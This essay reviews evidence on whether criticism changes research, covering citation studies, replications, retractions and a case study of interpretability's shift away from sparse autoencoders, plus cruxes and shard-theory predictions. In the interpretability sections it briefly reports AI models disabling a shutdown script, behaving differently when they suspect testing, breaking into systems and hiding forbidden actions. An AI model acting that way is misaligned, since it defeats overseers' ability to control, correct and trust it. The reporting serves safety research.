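In 2011, Banobi and colleagues tracked citations to seven fisheries papers from *Nature* and *Science* and to the 24 rebuttals of them. According to F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice*, the originals had 2,982 citations and the rebuttals had 323. Per year, the average original received about 17 times as many citations as the average rebuttal. Citations to the originals did not decline after the rebuttals appeared.

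Banobi and colleagues also read the citations to see what the citing authors thought. The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, reported that only 5% of the citations were critical of the original paper. Some authors cited a rebuttal as if it agreed with the paper it criticized. Rebuttals did somewhat better in less famous journals, possibly because they were longer there (about seven pages on average instead of two) and more likely to reach specialists. The study covered only seven original papers, so it is hard to separate these explanations.

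Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2023) examined a larger sample in *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, covering all 56 comments published between 2010 and 2020 in the *American Economic Review*, a leading economics journal. Most of the comments reanalysed an earlier paper's results. After a comment appeared, the original paper averaged 74 citations a year and the comment averaged seven.

Ankel-Peters and colleagues plotted each original paper's citations by year and found no drop after the comment. They judged the plots by eye, which could miss a small effect, but they were looking for the obvious change they thought a working system of self-correction should produce. They also cite Coupé and Reed, who compared papers targeted by 204 replications with similar papers that nobody had replicated and likewise found no citation penalty.

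Some comments only correct a detail, so Ankel-Peters and colleagues rated how important it was to cite each one alongside the original, and asked the authors on both sides for their opinions. The pattern held even for the comments that seemed most important. It also held in articles in the *Review* and two other journals from the same association, whose contributors should have known about the comments. Only 41 of the 205 references to the criticised papers in those articles also mentioned the comment.

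The survey found that critics and original authors often disagreed about whether the original contribution still held after the criticism, so a reader who knew both sides could reasonably keep citing the criticized paper.

Economists also have little incentive to write comments. In the 1980s comments made up more than 10% of the papers in the *Review*, but the share has since fallen to 2–3%. Orley Ashenfelter, a former editor, suggested that universities may give comments less weight in tenure decisions. Another former editor, Robert Moffitt, suspected that many people would rather write a new paper that criticises the old one, perhaps only implicitly. If he is right, some of the most effective criticism in economics appears in papers that are not labelled as comments, and a study of comments will not include it.

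### A citation is not a research decision

A paper can be highly cited despite many published rebuttals, as one of the disputed fisheries papers shows. In 2006 Boris Worm and colleagues argued that losing marine species damages what people get from the oceans. They also projected that all the fisheries then in operation would collapse by 2048, and their press release emphasised this claim. Ten rebuttals followed, but by January 2013 the paper had 799 citations and was among the most cited in its field.

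In *Citation Patterns of a Controversial and High-Impact Paper*, Branch (2013) examined how 664 later papers used Worm's paper. Only 11% mentioned the 2048 projection, while 40% cited the work on biodiversity. Worm's own co-authors mentioned the projection in one of the 55 cases where they cited the paper. Single-author papers mentioned it 28% of the time, compared with 2% for papers with ten or more authors. Mentions were also fairly common in journals on subjects such as business and religion. Branch attributes this pattern to people who knew about the controversy avoiding the projection.

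Branch had written one of the ten rebuttals, so he had some interest in finding that they worked. The projection was also never the paper's main point, and Worm's co-authors might have rarely mentioned it even if nobody had objected. But authors mentioned it more often in the first years after publication than later, as one would expect if news of the rebuttals was spreading. A paper can keep all its citations while most people who cite it ignore its most disputed claim. On the scale of responses, this could count as a revised claim, which a citation count would not detect.

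A rebuttal's low citation count may not mean much either. One reader of The Scholarly Kitchen commented that people in their field stop citing a paper once someone has discredited it, so they have no reason to cite the rebuttal. This cannot explain the fisheries results, since the original papers continued to be cited, but it may be true elsewhere.

Citation counts are an even less direct measure of decisions about what to work on. Barnes and Christiano's obfuscated arguments problem led other researchers to redesign AI debate. Anyone who writes about a new protocol will probably cite the original 2018 proposal, so a successful criticism can raise its target's citation count. A funder who reads a critique and quietly declines to renew a grant leaves no citation. The studies of letters and comments show that criticism rarely makes a paper less visible, but they provide much less evidence about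 whether it changes anyone's plans.

### Psychologists who saw the replications

Asking scientists directly gives more encouraging results. McDiarmid (2021), in *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs after Replication Evidence*, measured the beliefs of 1,096 psychologists before and after other researchers repeated well-known experiments on a large scale. Each psychologist read summaries of three original studies and estimated the size of each effect and the chance that it was more than trivially small. Between 12 and 18 months later, they read the replication results and made the same estimates again.

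McDiarmid then calculated how far their beliefs should have moved if they trusted the new results completely. He used a Bayesian model, which combines a person's earlier belief with new evidence and gives more weight to whichever is more precise. One of his examples goes as follows:

1. A psychologist's best guess is that the effect has a size of 0.25, on a scale where anything below 0.1 is trivial. They think there is an 85% chance that it is larger than 0.1.
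2. The replication finds an effect of only 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. The model measures precision as one divided by the variance, so this result counts about eight times as much as the psychologist's own estimate.
3. Combining the two gives a new best guess of about 0.07. The chance that the effect is larger than 0.1 should fall from 85% to about 27%.

The psychologists' average answers moved in the right direction, but not far enough.

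| What the replication implied | Confidence before | Confidence after | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| They should be less confident | 63% | 28% | 5% |
| They should be more confident | 68% | 80% | 97% |

Reasonable distrust of the replications could explain part of the gap. But a smaller gap remained when McDiarmid looked only at cases where the psychologist had given the replication the best possible ratings. When those replications counted against an effect, average confidence in it fell to 17%, compared with 4% under the model.

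He found little sign that people were protecting findings they liked. Those who most wanted a finding to hold up lowered their confidence more than others did when the replication went against it, mainly because they had started out more confident. Among people who started out equally confident, the more invested ones ended up only slightly more confident. But few participants were likely to be judging their own work, and authors may find it harder to give up a result than their colleagues do.

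McDiarmid showed these psychologists the evidence directly, so they could hardly overlook it. This fits Chen and colleagues' view that critical letters fail mostly because people do not see them. But he asked the psychologists only for a number, which is easy to change, and did not check whether they later dropped any projects.

He also showed them new data, while many critiques in alignment consist only of arguments. In *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?*, van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues (2023) also gave psychologists experimental results, describing four experiments that tested the same theory. The psychologists believed the theory more when more of the experiments succeeded, and close repetitions of an earlier experiment affected their belief more than looser ones. Neither study shows how much a good argument alone would have changed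 participants' minds.

### Retractions

A retraction is much harder to ignore than a letter, and it seems to change what scientists work on. Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2015) examined how more than 1,100 retractions affected earlier papers on similar subjects. Although these papers had not been retracted themselves, they lost 5–10% of their citations compared with carefully chosen controls, and the loss lasted. It was larger when the retracted paper involved fraud or misconduct than when it involved an honest mistake.

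Scientists also published fewer new papers in the affected fields, and less funding went to them. Publications and funding reflect research decisions more directly than citations do. In *Retractions* (2012), a working paper from the same project, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues thought scientists were probably avoiding these fields to protect their reputations, but could not rule out that scientists had instead learned that the field's foundations were weak. The difference matters because a scientist worried only about reputation will abandon sound work as well as unsound work.

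Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2015), in *The Career Effects of Scandal*, found that citations to a scientist's earlier, unretracted papers fell by about 10% after one of their papers was retracted. The penalty may depend on status. Clancy, in *Does Science Self-Correct?*, describes research by Jin, Jones, Lu and Uzzi on retracted papers with several authors. The most eminent tenth of the authors lost hardly any citations to their other work, while the rest lost significantly more.

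### When a leading scientist dies

Status may also discourage people from challenging a field's leaders. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research. It used the wording and keywords of papers to identify the small subfields each scientist had worked in, then compared these with similar subfields whose leading scientist was still alive.

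After a scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison predicted. People who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6% more. Most of this growth came from outsiders who had done little in the subfield before, and they were especially likely to write highly cited papers. The number of their papers in the top 1% for citations rose by about 38%. They worked on the subfield's usual questions, but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere and mostly did not build on the dead scientist's work.

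The leading scientists probably hadn't been blocking rivals' grants and papers, since in the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judged federal grant applications, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders stayed away because they did not want to challenge someone so prominent, which fits the larger growth after the deaths of the most cited scientists. Surviving collaborators in influential positions may also have kept outsiders away, though these results were less certain.

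When these scientists died, other people changed what they worked on, even though no new argument had appeared. This is good evidence that the people at the top of a field can affect its direction independently of the quality of their ideas, but weaker evidence that these scientists had been resisting good criticism. The newcomers did not generally overturn the subfield's accepted views. They published less in other areas to make room for the new work, so their total output did not rise.

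### Which findings carry over to alignment

The visibility problem is probably less serious in alignment research, where many researchers read the same forums and criticism often appears directly below the post it disputes. Anyone working on ARC's agenda could hardly have missed Matolcsi's series, which ARC recommended.

A community of specialists is probably not enough by itself to make criticism effective, though. Readers of the physics journals are more likely to be specialists than *Nature*'s are, but only about 15% of the papers that cited a criticised paper also cited the letter criticising it, and the criticism did not reduce the paper's citations.

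People outside alignment are probably more likely to miss criticism than people in the field. An academic or policymaker who finds a paper through a search engine may never see the forum discussion of its flaws, much as authors in business journals went on repeating the 2048 projection. Critics who want to reach these readers may need to publish outside the forums.

The average effects in these studies are also a poor guide to agendas that depend on a few people. If one letter in a hundred persuaded a laboratory to abandon its project, Chen and colleagues would probably not see it in their averages. In alignment, one such success could end an agenda. Gavin estimated that about four people were working on shard theory in 2023, so a critic who persuaded two of them would have changed the direction of half the work.

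Critics tend to choose prominent targets, which makes it harder to compare criticized work with uncriticized work. Chen and colleagues matched papers on citations but could not match them on how provocative they were. If provocative papers would otherwise have gained more citations than their matches, and criticism reduced their citations by about that difference, the comparison would show no effect. An alignment researcher would have the same difficulty comparing agendas that attracted critics with agendas that did not. Large agendas also tend to have the money and staff to continue for a while whether or not the critics are right.

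McDiarmid's results are most likely to apply where both sides already agree on what a test would show. In that case, alignment researchers would probably also change their beliefs in the right direction, but not far enough. The psychologists he studied could at least agree that a replication measured roughly the same effect as the original study. People who disagree about whether today's models resemble future ones agree on less, so a new experiment may not change their views.

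The effect of prominent scientists could be weaker or stronger in alignment than in the life sciences. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields that organise research differently. Newcomers to alignment can post a rival idea without an editor's permission, which should make it easier to challenge a leading figure. But they need money to work on the idea for several years, and a few funders, such as Open Philanthropy, can strongly influence who gets it.

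## Interpretability research from 2023 to 2026

Mechanistic interpretability is a good case for working out whether a laboratory changed course because someone criticised it or because its experiments failed, which citation counts cannot show. Critics published long objections to the field in 2023, and about two years later Google DeepMind reported the kind of test they had asked for.

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behavior by studying its internal workings. Their methods might therefore expose a model that behaves well only in tests.

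A neural network's internal state is a long list of numbers, called activations, that are hard to interpret individually. For example, one neuron in an early image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores several unrelated concepts in the same neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It learns a large dictionary of patterns, called latents, and rewrites each list of activations as a sum of just a few of them. If x is the list of activations, dᵢ a pattern in the dictionary and fᵢ the amount of it in the sum, a common version of the training minimises

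‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction of x, and the right-hand term penalises using many patterns. Researchers hope each latent will match one concept a person would recognise, such as a question mark or a lie. The formula doesn't guarantee this, and nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check the latents against.

### The 2023 critiques

Stephen Casper's *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023) argued that interpretability researchers judged their own work too kindly. It said that practitioners hardly used the field's tools, and that researchers tended to study toy problems, pick examples that worked, and rely on a lot of human effort that would not scale to large models. Casper wanted them to judge interpretability as an engineer would, by whether it did a job better than other methods.

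Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (August 2023) applied the same demand to the reasons people gave for doing interpretability research. Segerie started from a list of 20 such reasons by Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team. Nanda, among others, gave him feedback before he published.

Segerie mainly argued that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. For example, many researchers hoped to use it to catch deceptive models. Segerie thought that if DeepMind ever announced it had found deception in a language model, it would most likely have done so by prompting the model. He preferred to keep models reasoning in readable English and monitor their reasoning.

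Segerie also criticised enumerative safety, the plan to list every feature in a model and check the list for dangerous ones. If a model has a feature that responds to guns, for example, it might be dangerous, or it might just be able to recognise a gun. He thought that dangerous properties, such as the ability to hack or to flatter users, come from many features working together, so inspecting them one at a time would miss the danger.

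His last worry was how many people were working on interpretability. At one training programme in June 2023, 14 of the 16 research projects were on the subject. He asked DeepMind and OpenAI in particular for a written plan of what their interpretability teams expected to achieve.

### Replies from researchers

Richard Ngo disagreed strongly in the comments. He thought this was the wrong way to reason about new science, because nobody can list the uses of a breakthrough before it happens. Early researchers on electricity would have struggled to justify their work this way, and Galileo could not have defended astronomy by its practical benefits. Ngo thought interpretability was the best route to a principled understanding of deep learning, and that this was reason enough to do it. But he agreed that too many junior researchers had probably chosen it.

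Ngo's argument could be used to defend almost any basic research, including research that is going nowhere. Ryan Greenblatt gave a more testable account of what success would require. He thought mechanistic interpretability had to succeed very ambitiously to be useful, with researchers able to explain about 90% of what training had put into almost any randomly chosen part of a model. For a model with a trillion parameters, the explanations might come to at least 100 million words. Existing explanations fell far short of this standard. When researchers replaced part of a model with their explanation of it, the resulting model usually performed worse than a much smaller one, even when they had chosen a part because it was easy to explain.

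Rohin Shah of DeepMind, speaking for himself and not the company, described its interpretability work as mainly a bet on creating new abilities that other alignment methods could use. In AI debate, for instance, the debaters might criticise each other's internal reasoning as well as their stated arguments. He did not try to link each project to such a use. But he was keen on trying interpretability on practical tasks, because researchers who have misunderstood a model will fail at them. Some of his colleagues thought such tasks would distract from basic problems like superposition, and he had some sympathy with their view.

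At least one influential person at DeepMind had already accepted part of what the critics wanted, but the field as a whole moved in the opposite direction for a while. In October 2023 Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to extract readable features from a small language model, and DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs.

Segerie himself became more hopeful. More than a year after writing his post, apparently around the end of 2024, he reviewed it claim by claim and marked how well each had held up. SAEs had surprised him because friends had tried the same idea earlier without success. He now thought that enumerative safety might be possible, and that he had probably been wrong to worry that interpretability would help people build more powerful AI.

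His main complaint was still that he could not name a technique from mechanistic interpretability that beat ordinary methods at a realistic task with a purpose other than interpretability. He also noted that SAEs reconstructed models poorly, and that an SAE trained on a model with a hidden trigger might show no sign of the bad behaviour if the trigger never appeared in the SAE's training data. But his review is a good example of a critic revising his claims in response to a new result, which Ngo's earlier reply had not led him to do.

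### DeepMind's test of SAEs

While Segerie was becoming more optimistic, DeepMind's team was losing confidence in sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) wrote that they had invested a lot in SAEs without knowing how well the method worked. They reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with hard problems like detecting deception, researchers should already be able to use them to do something that other methods could not easily do.

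The team chose the task of detecting harmful intent, which means determining from a model's activations whether the user is asking for something harmful. The standard tool is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies the request as harmful if the total is high enough. Researchers set the weights by training the probe on labelled examples. An SAE probe works the same way but uses SAE latents as inputs, and the team restricted it to between one and 50 of them.

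A probe can do well on its training data by learning the wrong thing. If most of the harmful examples were long, for instance, it might learn to detect length. The team predicted that an SAE probe would be less prone to this than a linear probe, because it could use only a few latents, which would ideally represent concepts such as danger or violence. They expected that the SAE probe might do slightly worse on familiar data but would do better on unfamiliar data.

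The test went as follows:

1. The team took harmful requests from one public collection and harmless ones from another, and trained both kinds of probe on 4,046 examples. They used the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small open model.
2. They made some harmful requests harder to spot by adding jailbreaks, which are pieces of text meant to get round a model's safety training. They made some harmless requests look harmful by taking a dangerous question and asking the model only to count its words.
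3. They tested the probes on 3,850 examples from other collections, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks that the probes had not seen. For example, the model might now have to put a dangerous question into capital letters.

They scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and above 0.999 on unfamiliar data. Probes that used a single latent did worse. Those with five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar data, but their scores dropped more than the linear probe's on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

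The team suspected that the original SAEs had been trained on too little chat data, so they trained them further on the model's own conversations. This helped, but not enough. They also found that SAEs discard some relevant information. A linear probe trained on an SAE's reconstruction of the activations scored about 0.04 lower on unfamiliar data than one trained on the activations themselves.

SAEs did prove useful for exposing flaws in the data. Early on, one of the best latents for spotting harmless requests turned out to respond to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting them. The team removed this and similar differences from the data. That made the comparison somewhat unfair to SAEs, because the linear probe also benefited from the cleaning. But Kantamneni and colleagues had shown that simpler methods could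 find such problems too.

Smith and colleagues found the results disheartening but said these alone would not have made them change direction. Other groups had recently reported that SAEs did poorly at probing, at making models forget dangerous knowledge and at steering model behaviour. SAEs had succeeded mostly on narrow or artificial tasks. The team thought that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find a good use for them. They gave SAE research a lower priority but did not rule out returning to it, and they still recommended SAEs for exploring puzzling behaviour.

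### Objections to the test

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, was glad Smith and colleagues had run the experiment but thought they had drawn the wrong lesson from it. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better. In his view, the experiment tested the hypothesis that a classifier becomes more reliable when it depends on only a few concepts, which might be false however good the SAE is. Smith and colleagues partly agreed, since they had also become less sure that an ideal SAE should perform better.

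Marks also thought that losing to a linear probe should lower people's opinion of interpretability in general, because a probe used only to classify requests doesn't help anyone understand the model. If such a probe does the job, the job didn't require interpretability. He would have preferred a test in which people read the latents and removed the irrelevant ones. He and his colleagues had done this with a model that guessed people's professions from short biographies and had learned to rely on gender. They removed the gender-related latents without needing any examples that broke the correlation between gender and profession. Even on this task, someone later found that simply deleting gendered words worked well.

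A member of DeepMind's team replied that the decision was based on many failures, and that people cared about detecting harmful intent, so poor results on that task counted against SAEs whatever the reason. The same person agreed that the team could have chosen better tasks and asked for suggestions. Another researcher who had worked on the early experiments had become more doubtful about interpretability as a whole and had largely moved to other work.

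Marks had always treated SAEs as a rough tool for grouping a model's activity, but he came to see that many people had valued them as a step towards enumerative safety. He too conceded that those people probably did need to revise their views substantially. Segerie had attacked enumerative safety in 2023 but had since become more open to it.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov and colleagues fixed some parts of an SAE at random values and trained the rest. These partly random SAEs did nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard measures, including how easily people or models could describe the latents. This weakens the argument that good scores show SAEs find a model's real concepts. But the problem may lie more with the measures than with SAEs. The trained parts can learn to compensate for the random ones, and a measure that does not distinguish the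 two versions would also fail to detect a better SAE.

### Two laboratories change their plans

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main aim. The team would now choose problems that seemed important for making advanced AI go well, and measure its progress on proxy tasks, which have measurable results on today's models and resemble the problems researchers eventually want to solve. The team also recommended trying the simplest methods on these tasks before inventing anything complicated.

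Nanda and his colleagues gave several reasons. They were disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, their own included. SAEs still left large errors when they reconstructed a model's activations, and these showed no sign of going away. Most existing techniques also worked poorly on long chains of reasoning and on models that act as agents. Meanwhile, models had begun to do things worth investigating, such as resisting shutdown or behaving differently when they suspected they were being tested.

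The DeepMind team's main example came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests and found that the rate of misbehaviour had fallen to zero. But the model had also become better at noticing when it was being tested. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a pattern in the model's activations associated with this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The best version of the pattern came from comparing a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better. The DeepMind team noted that the pattern might itself contain something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would have changed more than the model's awareness of the test.

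A DeepMind investigation was simpler still. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its chain of thought and suspected that it was confused about which instruction mattered more. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they stopped without examining its activations. Segerie would probably have predicted this, since he had argued in 2023 that prompting and reading a model's reasoning would usually be enough.

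Anthropic had been the best-known group pursuing the ambitious approach. In 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the goal to a "highly precise and accurate MRI" that would fully reveal how a model works, and thought recent breakthroughs had put the field on the right track. But on 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's team had moved away over the past year from trying to fully explain models, and now prioritized work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

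Lindsey acknowledged that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but most of his reasons were about new needs. Recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so relying on their written reasoning is riskier. Claude models had also broken into real computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic wanted to know what the models had been "thinking" at the time, and their internal activity is an obvious place to look.

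This is almost the reverse of Segerie's argument. He had recommended monitoring models' written reasoning instead of studying their internals, a recommendation that becomes weaker the less models write down. Lindsey agreed that interpretability should be useful but saw more uses for it than Segerie did.

### Usefulness and understanding

Some of Anthropic's new tools translate activations directly into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One describes activations in words, and the other tries to rebuild them from the description alone. If the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, the description must have carried information about them. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases where the model believed it was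 being tested but did not say so.

The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward true descriptions. A 2026 forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that an explanation might describe a model as reasoning about a test when its activations contain no such reasoning. A safety team relying on the tool would then be monitoring thoughts the model never had. The post accepts that such tools may be useful, but says that "usefulness is not the same as understanding" and that researchers should be honest about which they are pursuing.

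The criticism is fair, but it does not show that Anthropic has fallen into the trap. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with independent methods, and agents with the tool did better than agents without it at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. Lindsey also said that such tools were not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence, even though Anthropic already based some of its monitors on them. A harder problem will arise when a tool produces a finding that no other method can check.

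Ngo objected to DeepMind's change of plan much as he had objected to Segerie two years earlier. He doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before coming up with them, and thought a rule requiring work to pay off within ten years would have steered them away from developing them. His larger complaint was that much of the field no longer even tried to solve alignment. Another researcher replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that some people sincerely expect such improvements to reduce the risk a great deal.

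DeepMind's team conceded that Ngo's kind of argument might be right. They had claimed only that one more researcher would probably achieve more by working on practical tasks, not that ambitious work should stop. They suggested that anyone following their curiosity should stop after about two weeks to look for a task that would confirm what they had found. This rule would make it hard to pursue an idea that needs years to show any result, though the team allowed longer periods in some areas. Chris Potts of Stanford, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, makes the related point that people who would rather improve models first and understand them later can reasonably wait and see, but should hope that somebody else is doing the work they have put off.

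The best new evidence for the ambitious side came from giving up SAEs in a different way. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers never needed to untangle neurons because most were not tangled. He had helped produce some of the original evidence for superposition, and now thinks he and his colleagues misread it.

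He retrained the old image model with ordinary improvements to its design. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer, but he could interpret 99–100% of them in the new version. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, he estimated that roughly 90% of neurons had one main function and another 7% had two related ones. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had estimated that about 1.7% of a language model's neurons were interpretable.

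Cammarata thinks that many neurons seem to have unrelated jobs because they have grown in steps. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last steps would think the neuron detected two unrelated things. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that people can describe neurons briefly and use the descriptions to predict when the neurons will be active.

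If Cammarata's claim holds up, DeepMind's results count against SAEs but are much weaker evidence about whether anyone can understand a whole model. The claim is far from settled. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and says that his percentages depend on what he counts as one job. Potts thought the essay was little more than a hunch, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Segerie's example of the gun also suggests that researchers could know what each neuron responds to and still not know what the model will do.

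### Critique or experiment

DeepMind moved people and time away from sparse autoencoders and then revised its whole plan, which is the highest level on the scale of responses. The four checks give mixed evidence about how much the critics influenced these changes.

The critiques came first, and Nanda had read Segerie's before it was public, but the delay before his team changed its plans counts against a direct effect. After both critiques appeared, the team spent much of a year on SAEs and judged them mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few latents. Casper and Segerie had objected to this habit of grading interpretability by its own standards. The team later said it had made significant tactical errors and would have progressed much faster with practical tasks.

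The change fits the critiques very closely. DeepMind compared SAEs with a simple alternative on a task that mattered to people outside interpretability, and it now recommends that others do the same, which is almost exactly what Casper had asked for. However, Shah was making a similar case inside DeepMind in 2023, so the team could have adopted the idea without reading either critic.

Two other causes explain the timing better than two posts from 2023 do. Several groups reported disappointing results with SAEs at about the same time, and models had become capable enough that researchers had better problems to work on.

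The team thanked Casper, Marks, Lindsey, Potts and others for making these points earlier, and especially Shah, for many long discussions and for having been right well before the rest of the team. It did not name Segerie, though it said the list was probably incomplete. But it doubted that it could have reached its conclusion about SAEs with any confidence without the practical tasks.

Criticism, much of it from colleagues, probably helped persuade the team to judge SAEs by what they could do, and the results then probably persuaded it to move on. The criticism mattered because a team that kept measuring reconstruction error could have improved its SAEs for years without learning that a linear probe did better. But the same arguments had been available throughout 2024, before the experiments that made them hard to ignore.

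The critics probably had less effect on Anthropic. Lindsey's team was already doing the practical work that DeepMind cited as an example to follow in 2025, and the reasons he gave a year later were mostly about what Claude and other models had started to do.

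## Cruxes and predictions written down in advance

DeepMind's team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after its prediction about them failed. But researchers can also be wrong about an experiment and not change their plans, because none of their decisions depended on the result.

A question is a crux for a decision only if at least one possible answer would reverse that decision. A team can predict whether a new monitoring method will beat the old one on next month's test, but that question is a crux only if the result could reverse a decision, for example if the team would drop the method after a loss.

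### When a result can change a decision

Suppose a team gives its agenda a 40% chance of success and is thinking of running an experiment. It expects a good result with a probability of 25%, and a good result would raise its estimate to 70%. A bad result would lower the estimate to 30%. These numbers fit together, because the two later estimates, weighted by how likely they are, average out to the present one:

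0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%

A good result would move the estimate by 30 points and a bad one by 10, so the expected movement is 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 10 = 15 points. Whether the experiment can redirect the team depends on how low the estimate would have to fall for the team to stop.

| The team would stop below | After a good result (70%) | After a bad result (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | It continues | It stops |
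| 25% | It continues | It continues |

The team learns the same amount in both rows, but the experiment is a crux for stopping only in the top row. If the team has never decided when it would stop, it cannot know which row applies.

The experiment might still be worth running in the case shown in the bottom row. A good result could lead the team to hire more people, which is a different decision, and a second failure might lower the estimate from 30% to below 25%. But a team that plans to rely on a series of tests should have some idea of how many failures it would take to change its decision.

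In decision theory, the value of information is how much better someone can expect their decision to be once they have the information. On that definition, the experiment is worth nothing to a team that is only deciding whether to stop, and would do so only below 25%. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make forecasts, uses the term for changes in belief instead. The data in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a code repository for its study of disagreements about AI risk, include three probabilities for each person and question:

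- the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100
- the probability that the answer to the proposed crux will be yes
- the probability of extinction if the answer is yes

One participant, under the alias Eve, put the risk of extinction at 3%. The proposed crux was whether, before 2030, AI would play a part in at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks and a breach would kill or injure at least 100 people. Eve gave this a 15% chance, but her estimate of extinction would stay at 3% if it happened, so the question has zero value of information for her.

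The repository relies on a separate software library for the general formula, but the expected movement in the team's example roughly illustrates how such a score could work. If Eve had said that a yes would raise her estimate to 10%, a no would have to lower it to about 1.8% for the average to remain 3%, and her expected movement would be about 2.1 percentage points. The score would not show whether she would do anything differently.

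### Double crux

Two people who disagree can look for a question that would move both of them. The Center for Applied Rationality, or CFAR, which runs workshops on reasoning, calls this double crux. For example, Ana wants a laboratory to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring and Ben does not. They might proceed like this:

1. Each of them looks for a belief that, if it turned out to be wrong, would change their mind about monitoring. Ana's is that models cannot carry out a long deceptive plan without writing some of it down. Ben's is that they can.
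2. They check that the question works in both directions. Ana would give up on monitoring if Ben were right, and Ben would support it if Ana were right.
3. They stop arguing about monitoring and look for evidence on this question. They might give a model tasks that require long plans, stop it from writing out its steps, and see how often it succeeds.

The search fails if Ben's real worry is that staff will ignore the monitor's warnings, since the experiment could then change only Ana's mind. It can also fail at the last step, if Ben thinks that tests on today's models are weak evidence about later ones. They would then need to settle that disagreement first, and it is much harder to test.

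CFAR described the core of the double crux method as fairly settled but its execution as still changing. Sabien also described the account as preliminary in *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook. A commenter on *Double crux a strategy for resolving disagreement* suspected that the crux itself might contribute little, and that the method may work mainly by giving people something to do other than try to win. If so, people could benefit from the exercise without finding a shared crux, but it would be less useful for choosing experiments.

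### Predictions about a mouse in a maze

Alex Turner's team works on shard theory, which holds that an AI learns separate influences that are active in different situations. In early 2023 the team studied a network that other researchers had trained to steer a mouse through mazes. During training, the network earned a reward when the mouse reached a piece of cheese, which was always in the five-by-five region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right.

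Team members wrote down their own predictions as they worked. After the first phase of experiments, Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, published *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, a list of questions for readers to answer before they saw the team's results. He promised to release the results whether or not they were impressive or matched his hunches. Because researchers are less likely to share experiments that found nothing, he also asked readers not to treat his decision to share the results as a clue to what they were.

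One question offered three descriptions of the network's goals and asked for probabilities that added up to 100%. Four readers gave these numbers:

| Reader | One goal that it plans towards | Several goals that depend on context | Something weirder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | "Depends on your definition" | 99% |
| B | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| C | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| D | 80% | 15% | 5% |

Turner's main behavioural prediction was that the network's behaviour would depend on the straight-line distance to the cheese as well as the number of steps to reach it. Cheese that looked close would more strongly trigger the influence that steers the network toward it. The network sees the whole maze at once, so if it were simply optimizing for quick reward, only the number of steps should matter.

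*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reported results for about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. Predictions based on three distances were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese. The straight-line distance helped predict the choice even after accounting for the number of steps. The paper concluded that the network had several goals that depended on context, a view that only reader B had thought more likely than not.

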